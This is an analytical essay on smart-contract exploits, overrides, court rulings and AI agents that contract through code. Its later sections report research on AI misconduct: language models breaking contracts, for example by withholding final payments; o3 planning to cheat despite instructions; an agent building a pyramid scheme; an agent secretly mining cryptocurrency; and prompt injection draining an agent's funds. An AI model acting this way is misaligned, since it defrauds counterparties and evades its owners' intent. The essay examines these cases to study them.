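Ethereum Classic's principles allow forks for upgrades and for faults in the blockchain itself, but never to reverse a transaction. Users can plan around this clear rule, but it doesn't guarantee that recorded transactions will stay in the ledger. In August 2020, attackers rented enough computing power to outdo the chain's miners, replaced thousands of recent blocks, and spent the same coins twice.

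Ethereum adopted no comparable rule. The owners of the frozen Parity wallets asked for a fork that would restore the deleted library. No thief had their ether, and hardly anyone doubted that they should be able to withdraw it, but in April 2018 a poll weighted by ether went 55% against them, and the money is still frozen. There may be good reasons for treating their case differently from that of The DAO, which had held around an eighth of all ether, and by 2018 a fork would have disrupted many more services. But nobody had published those reasons as a standard in 2016, so the owners could not have known which way the decision would go.

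Smaller chains still fork to undo exploits. Gnosis Chain forked to recover $9 million lost in the Balancer exploit, according to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*.

### Kolber's claim, and how contract law might treat code

Kolber replied to the purists that the code did not contain the parties' whole agreement. In *Not-So-Smart Blockchain Contracts and Artificial Responsibility*, he also says that a program has "artificial responsibility" when people give it control that they cannot easily take back. The DAO had a great deal of it. He imagines future contracts that lock hotel guests out of their rooms or drive cars off bridges, and argues that a strict commitment to the code makes such dangers worse. On this view, whoever chose to have no judge should have to defend that choice.

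If Kolber is right that the code was not the whole agreement, a court would have to look elsewhere for the rest. The law firm Porter Wright's *Avoiding smart contract conflicts despite ambiguity* (2020) suggests that American courts would look to the explanations people relied on. It starts from an English case of 1582, in which a man named Thoroughgood, who could not read, was not bound by a deed he had signed after someone explained it to him wrongly. Most users of a smart contract cannot read code, so they too depend on a description in ordinary language. If a vending machine offers two sodas for $1 and delivers one, the seller has broken the contract even though the machine worked as built.

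Porter Wright concludes that the parties' shared understanding of the code would probably bind them, even when the code clearly does something else. This goes further than the old cases, which canceled the document but did not enforce the explanation in its place. The reasoning also fits the depositors better than the attacker, who had read the code and was not relying on anyone's description of it. The Law Commission's reasonable-coder test would avoid this difficulty because it depends on what the code would mean to someone who can read it.

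Another problem is that a user can often reach the code without seeing any terms. In *Rensel v. Centra Tech*, an American case that Porter Wright discusses, the terms on a company's website required buyers of its tokens to settle disputes by arbitration. One buyer sent ether directly to the smart contract's address, and the court held that the arbitration clause did not bind him. Porter Wright thinks a simpler contract still existed, under which the company owed him the tokens.

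### Freezes by validators and committees

On 22 May 2025 an attacker took about $223 million from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain. A faulty overflow check let the attacker deposit almost nothing and receive credit for an enormous share of a pool. The attacker moved about $60 million to Ethereum. Sui's validators then began ignoring transactions from the attacker's accounts, which froze the other $162 million. A transaction on Sui needs approval from validators who together hold more than two-thirds of the stake, so validators with a third of it can block any account.

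The freeze kept the money from the attacker but did not return it to the depositors, because only the attacker had the keys. The validators therefore voted on an upgrade that would let a designated address make two transfers as though the attacker had signed them. Votes counted in proportion to stake, and the Sui Foundation abstained. By 29 May, validators with about 91% of the stake had voted in favor. The money went to a wallet that Cetus, the Sui Foundation and OtterSec controlled jointly.

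Sui's validators did in a week what had taken Ethereum's users almost five weeks, and no rival chain split off. As with The DAO, it was obvious that the developers had not intended the result. But the validators can use the same power to freeze any account and then sign transactions for it, and in May 2025 there was no written rule for when they would do so.

An intervention on Arbitrum in April 2026 involved far fewer people. Arbitrum is a network that processes transactions cheaply and records the results on Ethereum. Its Security Council has 12 members, any nine of whom can change the network's contracts immediately in an emergency. On 18 April thieves took tokens worth about $292 million from KelpDAO, a DeFi service that used a messaging system made by the company LayerZero. CryptoPotato's *Arbitrum Freezes $70 Million in ETH Linked to KelpDAO Exploit* reports LayerZero's explanation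 that the thieves had compromised computers that supplied data to the system, so it approved a false message. The thieves deposited the stolen tokens as collateral at a lending service and borrowed ether.

Two days later the council moved 30,766 ether, worth about $71 million, from the thieves' address on Arbitrum to a frozen wallet. According to Bitcoinist's *Arbitrum Acts Fast* (2026), nine members voted for the transfer after hours of debate and with information from law enforcement about who the thieves were. Critics replied that a network whose council can freeze funds should not be called decentralized.

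The council said that only a further vote by holders of Arbitrum's token could release the ether. Frances (2026), in *Arbitrum Freezes $71M in ETH Linked to Kelp DAO Exploit*, regards this handover as an important limit on the council, but it is weaker than it appears. The council could have used the same power to send the ether anywhere instead of to a frozen wallet, so users depend on at least four of the 12 members refusing to misuse it.

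Six months later the council used its power again after the Binance theft, which did not involve a flaw in any smart contract. According to Coin Insider's *Arbitrum Vote Could Return Frozen Binance Hack Assets*, the council set aside 8,426 ether and about 74.6 million of Arbitrum's own tokens on 30 October. Binance asked for them back, and token holders were due to finish voting on a proposal to return them by 4 December. Under the proposal, the assets could not be handed over while any court order prevented it, and a court in Abu Dhabi had already issued an injunction naming the Arbitrum Foundation. Binance would have to give the assets up if a court decided they belonged to someone else, and would cover the council members' legal costs without limit.

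These conditions make a mistaken transfer easier to correct, because a court can still rule on who owns the assets. But the council first used this power on the proceeds of a DeFi exploit and then extended it to an ordinary theft from a company, and nothing in the mechanism prevents its use in other kinds of dispute.

### Emergency pauses

A developer can also build a pause function into a single contract. The contract stores a value recording whether it is paused, and each important function checks that value first and reverts if the contract is paused. Only certain key holders can change the value, and a careful developer requires several of them to agree.

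A pause takes effect as soon as a validator includes it in a block. It applies to everyone, so the key holders do not have to decide who is a thief. But it cannot reverse anything, and a flash-loan exploit is over within one transaction. Pausing is most useful when an attack needs several transactions or when others are likely to copy it.

A pause can also hurt honest users. Suppose a borrower owes $700 against collateral worth $1,000, and the lending pool allows anyone to liquidate the loan when the collateral falls below $875. The developers pause everything for a day, during which the collateral falls to $850. The borrower would have repaid part of the loan but couldn't, and someone liquidates the loan as soon as the pause ends. A better pause would stop new loans and large withdrawals but still allow repayments. It would also expire after a few days unless the key holders renewed it,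 so that a lost or stolen key could not freeze the contract forever.

### Escrow with an arbitrator

A pause does not settle who should get the money. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, proposed a way to settle this in *b-money*, a 1998 design for digital cash that preceded Bitcoin. Each contract would name an arbitrator and state the most that each party could owe if things went wrong. Everyone, including the arbitrator, would pay that amount into a special account at the start. The money would be released only when all of them had signed the same settlement.

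Suppose a designer agrees to build a website for $1,000. The buyer deposits $1,500, the designer $500 and the arbitrator $200. If the site is good, they all sign a settlement that gives the designer $1,500, the buyer $500 and the arbitrator $200 plus a fee from both. If the buyer says the site is bad, the arbitrator looks at it and at the messages between the buyer and the designer, then proposes how to divide the money. The buyer could still refuse to sign, but would then lose the use of $1,500. The arbitrator has a reason to be fair because they could lose their deposit and their reputation.

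This arrangement lets people make agreements about things that no formula can check, since the code only has to count signatures. But anyone whose signature is necessary can refuse to sign until they are offered more. A designer who is richer than the buyer might wait until the buyer gives in. Many later escrow contracts therefore release the money when any two of the three have signed. That removes the deadlock, but it also lets the arbitrator and one party collude to take the other's money.

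Dai also described what would happen if the parties could not agree even with the arbitrator's help. Each party would publish a proposed settlement with supporting evidence. Every b-money participant keeps a separate copy of everybody's balances, and each participant would decide who was right and adjust that copy accordingly. The design therefore already included a fork as the last resort for settling disputes, close to what Ethereum's users did in 2016.

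Escrow suits a few parties who can choose an arbitrator in advance and wait for a decision. A lending pool has thousands of depositors who do not know one another, and it has to pay out within seconds. It could send only unusually large withdrawals to an arbitrator, but those are often the ones traders and liquidators need quickly.

### How courts find intent when programs trade

Courts have long experience in working out what people meant, but this is harder when programs make the deal for both sides, as in *Quoine v B2C2*, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in 2020.

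In April 2017 an error at Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange, left its market for ether and bitcoin with hardly any offers. Quoine's software flagged some customers who had borrowed to trade as no longer having enough collateral, and bought ether for them at the best price available. A program belonging to B2C2, a trading firm, sold the ether at about 10 bitcoin each, some 250 times the market rate. B2C2 received over 3,000 bitcoin for about 309 ether. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

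Quoine argued that the customers had made a mistake and that B2C2 had taken advantage of it. A mistake about the terms of a contract can make it void if the other party knew about the mistake. Because the programs were deterministic and did only what their programmer had told them to do, the court considered his state of mind when he wrote the relevant part, and anything he learned between then and the trade. It had to decide whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone who was mistaken would ever accept that offer, and whether he was trying to profit from the mistake.

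B2C2's programmer had put in the extreme price as a fallback for when the market had too few offers to calculate a normal one. The majority found that he had not set a trap. They also held that the customers had been wrong about how the exchange would behave, not about the terms of the trades. Quoine had therefore broken its contract by reversing the trades. One judge, Jonathan Mance, disagreed. He would have asked what an honest trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and he considered it obvious that something had gone badly wrong.

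The majority's test is much more lenient toward a trading program written months earlier than toward one written to attack a particular flaw, because an attacker who writes an exploit knows exactly what he is relying on. It is less clear how the test would apply to a program whose writer could not have predicted the offer. The trial judge had left open how the law should treat an AI system that could be said to have a mind of its own.

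American prosecutors have mostly relied on the law against wire fraud, which asks whether the defendant lied to get the money.

In *United States v. Eisenberg*, a jury in 2024 convicted the Mango Markets trader of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud. On 23 May 2025 Judge Arun Subramanian acquitted him of wire fraud because the prosecutors had not proved a material misrepresentation, which the charge requires. This is a false statement important enough to influence the victim's decision. He vacated the other two convictions because, as Venable's *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case* (2025) explains, the prosecutors had not linked the trading closely enough to New York, where they had brought the case. According to DL News, the judge found no evidence that Mango had terms of service or that pressing its "borrow" button committed anyone to repay. Eisenberg had not misstated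 what his collateral was worth either, since the platform measured that itself. The prosecutors have appealed, and in their brief of December 2025 they argue that "borrow" implies repayment in plain English and that Mango's user guide required borrowers to pay interest and keep enough collateral. The acquittal still stood in November 2026, and the appeal appears to be undecided.

*United States v. Peraire-Bueno* concerned two brothers, Anton and James, who took about $25 million in 12 seconds in April 2023. Their victims ran programs that made sandwich trades, buying a token just before someone else's large purchase and selling it just after. UA.News' *US court acquits brothers in $25M Ethereum case* (2026) describes how the brothers posted eight purchases as bait when their own validator was about to propose a block. A validator normally has to sign a commitment to a block before an intermediary,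 called a relay, reveals the contents. The brothers signed a version that was invalid because two of its fields were zero, and the relay did not check it. They then built a different block, in which the programs bought tokens as planned and the brothers sold to them. Again, prosecutors had to prove a material misrepresentation. The jury could not agree in November 2025, and on 16 November 2026 Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted both brothers, ending the case. She held that the bait purchases made no promise to anyone and that the zeros could not have influenced a relay that did not check them. Steptoe's *SDNY Crypto-Fraud Acquittal Highlights Limits Of Wire Fraud Statute* (2026) adds that she did not accept the validator's signature as a promise to publish a valid block, since it might have meant only that the signer would propose the block or pay a penalty.

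Eisenberg's jury reached a verdict, so if the prosecutors win their appeal, the court can restore that verdict without another trial. The brothers' jury reached no verdict, and the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Martin Linen Supply Co.* (1977) that the government cannot appeal an acquittal after a hung jury.

Neither judge decided whether the developers had intended the outcome. Judge Clarke accepted that the brothers might have frustrated the "spirit" of the relay software's design. Protos' *Code is Law* reports her saying that she was not ruling on whether they had acted morally or had committed an uncharged crime. So an outcome can be an exploit without being wire fraud. One juror had told prosecutors after the mistrial that "finding the appropriate standard was a struggle", according to IBTimes UK's *MIT-Educated Brothers Walk Free as Judge Declares $25 Million Ethereum Heist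 Mistrial*.

The rulings give "code is law" some narrow support, since both judges asked what the software did and found no rules beyond it. But Eisenberg had also pushed up the price of Mango's token on other exchanges, and WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) points out that the court did not treat what Mango's code allowed as relevant to those trades. Courts in Ontario, by contrast, treated the 2021 exploit of Indexed Finance, another DeFi service, as theft, according to Blockworks' *'Code is law,' revisited*.

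That case also shows how little a ruling may achieve. The accused man, Andean Medjedovic, was on the run when Blockworks wrote about him in 2025, and one of Indexed Finance's founders said that another hacker had since stolen the money from him. A court cannot sign a transaction without a key, so it needs a defendant it can find, or somebody like the Arbitrum Foundation who can move the assets and will obey.

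### The dilemma of override

Anyone who can undo an exploit can also undo an outcome that everybody intended. Developers cannot limit this power to reversing exploits in code, because a program that could recognize every exploit would make a judge unnecessary. But without this power, mistakes cannot be reversed. Fabian Vogelsteller, an Ethereum developer quoted by Blockworks, said that if nobody owns a system, nobody can fix it when it breaks.

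A rough calculation shows when an override is worth having. Let a be the chance each year of an exploit that empties a contract, and r the share of the money that an override would recover. Let b be the chance each year that somebody misuses the override, and c the share of the money lost if they do. The override saves money on average if

a · r > b · c

Suppose, using invented figures, that a contract has a 5% chance each year of being drained by an exploit, and that an override would recover 70% of the money, about the share that Sui's validators froze. The override then saves 3.5% of the contract's money a year on average. If there is a 2% chance each year that thieves steal the override keys and take everything, it costs 2% on average, so it is worth having. For an older contract with only a 1% chance of an exploit, the override saves 0.7% and still costs 2%, leaving depositors worse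 off. This suggests giving a new contract an override that expires once the code has gone a few years without an exploit.

The calculation leaves out people whose money is never touched but who have to worry that it will be. It also assumes that developers can choose to have no judge, which is only partly true. They can leave an override out of their contract, but they can't stop a blockchain's users from forking. The DAO had no override, and Ethereum's users improvised one over five weeks by forking. *Smart contracts beyond the age of innocence*, published on Bentham's Gaze on the day of the exploit, argued that contracts holding large sums should have a built-in outside mechanism, perhaps a social one, for releasing significant amounts. Depositors can at least examine such a mechanism before they pay in.

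*Limited powers* reduce c, the damage from misuse. If key holders can freeze money for a week but never move it, a thief who steals their keys gains nothing directly. A freeze doesn't recover the money, so someone else must be able to return it, preferably a larger group that is harder to corrupt. The limit should be in the code. The Arbitrum council promised to leave the ether to a vote, but nine members could have broken that promise.

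*Delays* help whoever would otherwise act too late. The 27-day rule gave Ethereum's users time to argue, while the Cetus attacker got $60 million out before the validators could stop him. A delay on large withdrawals would have made that harder, but it would also have inconvenienced honest customers. Delaying the override protects users from the judge, much as a delay before an upgrade protects them from the developers. But the override has to take effect before the money can leave, so a week-long override delay can't prevent theft if withdrawals take only a day.

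Published criteria would have let the owners of the Parity wallets at least argue that their case met them. The criteria can't be completely precise, or developers would put them in the contract. A rule such as "We will reverse a withdrawal only if the depositor received more than was owed and the code's own documentation shows it" leaves room for argument about what was owed, but it rules out freezing an account because its owner is unpopular.

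Written terms could also make courts more predictable. Steptoe suggests that clearer rules or binding terms might have brought the brothers' case closer to spoofing, in which a trader on a regulated market places orders they intend to cancel. An attacker could avoid terms on a website by calling the contract directly, as the buyer in *Rensel* did. But developers could have the contract reject anyone who has not signed a statement accepting the terms. The code would only need to check the signature, because a judge could read the statement.

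## Agents bound only by code

A signed statement of terms is useful only if a court can reach whoever signed it. An AI agent that controls its own key can sign as easily as a person, but nobody can jail it, and it may own nothing except what the key controls. For now, a person or company usually operates the agent. But *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) describes tools that already let developers run agents on decentralized networks, where it may be impossible to identify or disable the agents.

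Suppose two such agents enter into a smart contract. No court has authority over them, neither knows how the other has behaved in the past, and they share no trade customs. The code is then the only thing that binds them.

### What courts and customs add to a contract

In economics, a complete contingent contract specifies what each party must do and receive in every possible situation. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) explains why people hardly ever write one. They can't foresee everything, and drafting terms for unlikely events isn't worth the effort. Some facts matter to the parties, but no court could verify them. The parties also sometimes leave gaps on purpose, because they expect to renegotiate or to let a better-informed judge fill them.

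Even a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 is incomplete. Neither side means that the seller must deliver after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or that the buyer must pay for rotten peas.

A smart contract's bytecode gives a result for every possible input, so in that sense the contract is complete. It can still be as incomplete as the promise about the peas, because T, the set of outcomes the code permits, may contain outcomes that neither party intended. If the pea seller had put down a deposit, the code would give it to the buyer after the hurricane. A judge can fill a gap in a written contract, but in a smart contract the program has already determined the outcome.

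Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that the reward functions of AI systems are incomplete for similar reasons. They borrow an example from earlier AI safety research about a robot that learns to carry boxes across an empty room. When somebody later puts a vase in its path, the robot knocks it over because its reward depends only on boxes. A human worker whose contract pays her by the box would walk around the vase, because she expects that if she broke it, her employer would charge her or fire her, other employers would hear about it, and she would feel ashamed. Courts and customs have in effect added a term about vases to her contract. They also protect her by excusing her from finishing the job if her employer locks her out.

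These implied terms usually work without a lawsuit. The worker only has to predict how other people would judge her, and her employer can rely on her doing so. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that designers cannot avoid misspecified rewards, and that AI systems will need the same ability to predict which actions a community would condemn. Two agents bound only by code have no community to judge them, so an agent that broke the vase would still collect its full payment.

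Larger automatic payments may make matters worse. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite work by the economists Holmström and Milgrom on teachers. If a school pays by test scores, teachers spend time on test practice and neglect creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure, so a fixed salary can be better. A smart contract likewise can reward only what it can measure, and no judge will consider the rest. One remedy that needs no judge is to give the party whose unmeasured decisions matter most a share of the final profit, if that profit is recorded on the blockchain.

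### Whether to join

An example with invented figures shows how a possible exploit affects the decision to sign. A contract would bring each of two agents a gain of 10, and each must deposit 100. With probability q, the other party finds an unintended way to take the deposit, and the victim then gets none of the gain. Joining pays on average only if

10(1 − q) > 100q

which means that q must be below 1/11, or about 9%. An agent that is 90% sure its deposit is safe should therefore refuse.

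If the agent can lose at most 20, the condition becomes 10(1 − q) > 20q, and the agent can accept any q below 1/3. A judge who recovers 80% of stolen deposits on average has the same effect, but the judge's powers could be misused. The agents could avoid that risk by dividing the deal into five stages and depositing only 20 at a time, so that a victim loses one deposit and leaves. But deposits are often meant to stop a party from walking out halfway, and a small one does this less well.

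The two agents may face different values of q. Suppose one finds a usable flaw in a fifth of all contracts and the other never finds any. The stronger agent is safe and wants to join. The weaker one faces a q of 20% and refuses, although both would gain 10 if they dealt honestly. The stronger agent may not intend to exploit anything, but the weaker one can't check that.

The stronger agent also cannot easily solve this by paying the weaker one to join. The weaker agent expects to lose 12 by joining (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100), so it would need more than 12 in advance. An honest partner gains only 10 from the contract and cannot afford this, but a partner that plans to use any flaw it finds expects to gain 28 (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 100) and can. The weaker agent therefore has reason to fear any partner that can offer enough.

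Such differences in skill are realistic, even between agents that use the same model. The agent in a16z crypto's experiment, for instance, succeeded far more often once it had guidance. A weaker agent could reduce q by hiring an auditor, which costs money, or by insisting on a contract that has held a lot of money for years, which rules out any agreement that needs new code.

### Repeated dealing and new identities

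People who cannot go to court often keep their promises because they want to do business again. Suppose an agent earns 10 in every round of honest dealing. In any round it could instead take 100, after which nobody would deal with it again. Let d be its discount factor, the value it places now on receiving 1 in the next round. Honest dealing is worth

10 + 10d + 10d² + … = 10/(1 − d)

This is at least 100 only if d is at least 0.9. If the agent discounts the future only because the dealings might end, each round must have at least a 90% chance of being followed by another, which means an average of at least ten rounds.

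The calculation assumes that the others will recognize the agent if it comes back. On a blockchain anyone can create a new address for free, so a thief can take the 100, start again under another name, and lose none of its later earnings. The theft brings in 90 more than honest dealing, so to deter it, a new identity would have to cost at least 90/d in the following round. For an agent with a discount factor d of 0.9, that is 100. But an honest newcomer with the same discount factor would then pay 100 to enter a business worth 100 and gain nothing. Entry fees work better among patient agents. At a discount factor of 0.99, a fee of 91 is enough, and the business is worth 1,000.

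A refundable deposit would be cheaper for honest agents than a fee. But someone would have to decide when an agent had forfeited it, which requires judgment that code alone can't supply.

Developers are trying to give agents lasting reputations. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) describes the ERC-8004 standard, under which one registry gives each agent an identity, another records feedback from those the agent has dealt with, and a third is meant to record checks on its work. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) counted 386,665 identities and 527,270 feedback records on 3 August 2026, or about 1.4 records per identity. Many of the registrations are placeholders with no active agent, according to research cited in *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026). The registry for checks was not on the main networks in May, when the data for *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*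 (2026) were collected. Each identity is also a token of a type that owners can normally sell, so a thief might buy an identity with a good reputation.

Payment records are no better as references. x402, a protocol that lets agents pay for data and computing with stablecoins (tokens meant to hold a fixed value, such as one dollar), has processed hundreds of millions of payments. But *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows that this number is not a reliable measure of use by agents. An interested party can create payments almost for free, because an intermediary covers the gas, and nothing on the blockchain identifies who controls a payment. An agent could presumably pay itself to build up what looks like a long history of satisfied customers.

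Even accurate histories may not help much. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six language models play four games in which each player gains by exploiting the others but all do better if everyone cooperates. They told each model to maximize its own points, then compared several arrangements that in theory make cooperation worthwhile. A score of 0 is what players get if everyone defects, and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates.

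| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| A single game with no help | 0.07 |
| New partners each round, with their histories and those of their past partners | 0.23 |
| New partners each round, with their own histories only | 0.32 |
| The same partner every round | 0.59 |
| A mediator that plays for whoever delegates to it | 0.70 |
| A contract that makes payments depending on what players do | 0.80 |

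The chance of another round was 80%, more than enough to sustain cooperation in these games. Yet reputation produced much less cooperation than repeated play with the same partner, and adding more history reduced cooperation further. The models even cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history. Some of the models were old or small, so better ones may use reputations more sensibly.

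### Promises and formal contracts

*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja and Zimmermann, 2026) tested what language models do when nothing enforces a contract. In the main setting, a caterer agrees to supply meals over several weeks and a customer agrees to pay in installments. Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol each played against a program that kept to the contract as long as the model did.

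GPT-5.6 Sol broke the contract in 90% of its games as the customer, usually by withholding the last payment after all the meals had arrived. As suppliers, the models broke it in 16% to 42% of games. In one case, Claude Opus 5 delivered meals until the remaining payments no longer covered the cost of ingredients, then stopped. Making the contract easier to fulfill did not make breaches less frequent, so difficulty was not the main reason for them.

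The researchers had told the models to maximize their own gain, which a model might reasonably take as permission. When the researchers added an instruction not to break the contract first, or told the models they would deal with the same party again, the rate fell substantially, to between 2.8% and 13.1%. But the models also earned less, especially as suppliers, so an owner who cares only about profit has a reason to leave such instructions out.

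The models also wrote incomplete contracts. Without a specific prompt, none added a clause for a contingency such as a missed delivery. In one environment, when ingredient prices and losses varied a lot, only three of the nine model pairings reached agreements that benefited both sides on average.

A formal contract prevents an agent from withholding the last payment. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) studies agents that learn by trial and error and can agree to automatic transfers of reward. One agent proposes a contract, and any other can veto it. If all accept, they can still act as they like, but the contract changes the reward for each action.

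One example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The proposed contract makes a player who defects pay 1.5 to the other. If both defect, the payments cancel out. The table gives one player's reward.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, no contract | −1 | −3 |
| Defect, no contract | 0 | −2 |
| Cooperate, with contract | −1 | −1.5 |
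| Defect, with contract | −1.5 | −2 |

Without the contract, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both end up with −2. The contract makes cooperating the better choice whatever the other does, so both get −1. Each player therefore has a reason to accept it before play begins.

Christoffersen and colleagues proved that in any game where the agents can see the full state and choose from a rich enough set of contracts, every stable outcome has the highest possible total reward. An outcome is stable if no agent could do better by changing its behavior at any point in the game. The agent proposing the contract keeps the whole benefit, because it can offer the others just enough to make accepting no worse than refusing. The guarantee fails if more than one agent can make proposals.

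They then trained groups of two, four and eight agents on five games. In Cleanup, agents eat apples that grow only while a nearby river is fairly clean. Cleaning the river earns nothing by itself, so the contract pays agents for each piece of waste they remove. In Emergency Merge, slow cars block an ambulance on a road where two lanes join, and the ambulance can pay them to let it through.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents with contracts reached the highest possible total payoff at every group size. The harder games needed a training method in which the agents first practiced under random contracts and then learned which to propose and accept. With this method, they almost always matched or beat a single controller trained to run all the agents together. Agents that trained selfishly without contracts did much worse, except in a two-agent game where they rarely got in each other's way.

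The experiments were not designed to test whether agents would game the contracts, and they made several kinds of gaming impossible. The simulator tracked exactly what each agent did and adjusted the agent's reward accordingly, so there was no oracle to deceive and, as the researchers note, agents could not break a contract. The researchers also wrote the contracts' rules by hand and let agents choose only a number, such as the payment for each piece of waste, so an agent could not add a hidden loophole.

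Some of the rules nevertheless look open to gaming. Apples need only a fairly clean river, but the Cleanup contract pays for every piece of waste removed, so a cleaner could keep collecting payments for work that no longer helped anyone. In Emergency Merge, the payment rises with a car's distance behind the ambulance, so a car could earn more by staying farther back than necessary. The main results would hardly reveal such gaming, because they measure the group's total reward, which payments between agents do not change.

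In Tewolde and colleagues' contract condition, the models wrote contracts and voted on which to use. The average score was 0.80, but scores differed widely between models. One version of Gemini 3 Flash averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56, though its result varied a lot between games, and GPT-4o averaged 0.45. In these games no player can average more than 1 unless others get less, so contracts may have raised the total while letting some models profit at the expense of others. These contracts only had to list payments for a few possible moves. A contract with thousands of lines of code would give a skilled drafter far more room to profit in this way.

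### Giving agents access to smart contracts

Marino and Juels are mainly concerned with how agents could harm people. They argue that four properties of blockchains would make an agent's mistakes and misdeeds unusually hard to control: no central authority can stop a transaction, nobody can reverse one, addresses do not reveal who owns them, and strangers can trade without trusting each other. They derive three kinds of harm from these properties.

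*Autonomy* means people may be unable to stop or undo what an agent does. *Anonymity* means they may be unable to tell which agent did something, or whether an agent did it. *Automaticity* means a smart contract guarantees payment, so an agent can recruit helpers who would never trust it.

Their main example is an agent whose owner tells it to increase its cryptocurrency holdings however it sees fit. The agent sets up a pyramid scheme as a smart contract, which keeps taking money from new victims even after someone shuts the agent down. This is specification gaming, since the owner presumably did not want a fraud. It also reverses the usual roles in an exploit, because the agent writes the contract and the depositors misread it.

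The real incidents they report are less sinister. An agent called Lobstar Wilde sent someone tokens worth $450,000 instead of an intended $100 tip. An attacker injected a command that made another agent, AIxbt, send him about $100,000 in ether. Researchers at Alibaba found that an agent they were developing had opened hidden network connections to mine cryptocurrency, although nobody had told it to. The first two cases show that agents make expensive errors and that people can manipulate them. Only the third involves an agent pursuing money in a way its developers did not want, and that agent used their computers rather than a smart contract.

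Marino and Juels concede that the four properties have exceptions. Most people eventually exchange cryptocurrency through companies that check customers' identities, and the issuers of many stablecoins can freeze the coins. The freezes on Sui and Arbitrum are further exceptions. Agents that pay each other in a freezable stablecoin are therefore not bound only by code, since the issuer can intervene and must obey its country's courts. The paper's case is strongest for agents that hold a currency like ether and don't need to exchange it for ordinary money.

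Proposed safeguards include testing agents before giving them access to cryptocurrency, limiting what they can spend, requiring a human signature for unusual payments, and building kill switches into contracts that agents deploy. A spending limit would have prevented most of Lobstar Wilde's loss without anyone having to decide what the agent meant to do. A kill switch creates the same dilemma as any other override.

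### Agents that follow the law or a contract's purpose

Another approach is to change the agents instead of the contracts. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) describes a field of research that aims to design AI systems to follow legal rules, principles and methods. Such an agent would obey the law even where no court could punish it.

Exploits are a hard case for an agent that follows the law, because American and Canadian courts have treated them differently. The agent would have to decide which country's law applied to a contract between strangers. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) adds that laws made by and for people may be unsuitable for much more capable systems, and that those systems might come to shape the laws they are supposed to follow.

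An agent could instead treat a contract's evident purpose as binding. It would use the code only in ways a reasonable reader would recognize as part of the bargain, even when other uses were profitable. It would not borrow $100,000 from a lending pool against $2,000 of tokens, and it would return the pea seller's deposit after the hurricane. This is close to what Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want from AI systems in general. They do not propose giving an agent a fixed list of values, because the right action depends on the circumstances. For example, perhaps nobody would mind a robot breaking a vase if the boxes it was carrying contained urgent medical supplies.

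Contract law suggests how an agent might identify a purpose. Linarelli (2019), in *Advanced Artificial Intelligence and Contract*, explains that English and American courts go by what the parties said and did, not what they privately meant. He argues that an AI system that can take part in exchange on these terms could be a party to a contract, but it would need to understand the norms people bring to their dealings. An agent could apply the same test to a contract's documentation and to any messages between the parties. Two agents that applied it would agree about the peas, but might still disagree about front-running or the voting rules of The DAO.

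Agents that would never use a flaw would help others even if nobody could identify them individually. In the earlier example, the weaker agent refused to join because its partner could find a flaw 20% of the time. If a share s of possible partners would never use a flaw, the risk falls to 0.2(1 − s). The weaker agent should join if this risk is below 1/11, which is the case when s is more than 6/11, or about 55%.

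Keeping the share that high is difficult because a partner willing to exploit flaws expects 28 from the contract, while an honest one gets 10. Owners who want the most money will choose the first kind unless something else discourages them. An agent could publish its instructions, but nobody can yet inspect a language model and determine how it will treat an unfamiliar loophole. In METR's tests, o3 often planned to cheat despite clear instructions, which suggests that published instructions would be weak evidence of how an agent will behave.

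### When code is enough

Some agreements leave no gaps for courts or customs to fill. Suppose two agents that know nothing about each other want to exchange 10 ether for 30,000 digital dollars. A short contract can accept both deposits and then pay each agent what the other deposited, in one transaction. Until both deposits have arrived, either agent can withdraw its own. Everything the contract refers to is on the blockchain, so it needs no oracle, and no duties remain after the exchange. The parties can write down every outcome they intend, and someone can prove that the code permits no others.

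For strangers of this kind, code may also be the only commitment they can rely on. Sajja and Zimmermann's results show that a bare promise can be worth little, and on a blockchain a reputation may be fake or stolen. But an agent, unlike most human depositors, can read a contract's bytecode before it deposits anything, and it knows that this bytecode will run whoever the other party is. The better agents become at reading code and proving what it does, the more agreements they can safely make this way.

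Agreements about the outside world can come close to being bound only by code. Linarelli describes Fizzy, an insurance product from the French company AXA that ran on Ethereum and automatically paid passengers whose flights were more than two hours late. Passengers on late British trains, by contrast, had to fill in a form and wait up to 28 days. Fizzy depended on someone to report arrival times, but "more than two hours late" is hard to dispute, and a passenger risked only the price of the insurance.

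The catering contract is harder. Code could hold the customer's last payment from the start so that GPT-5.6 Sol could not withhold it, but the contract would need outside confirmation that the meals had arrived and were fit to eat. The agents could instead exchange one meal for one payment at a time, as x402 allows for data and computing. A dishonest caterer could still send a bad meal, then repeat this with another customer under a new name, but each customer would lose only the price of one meal.
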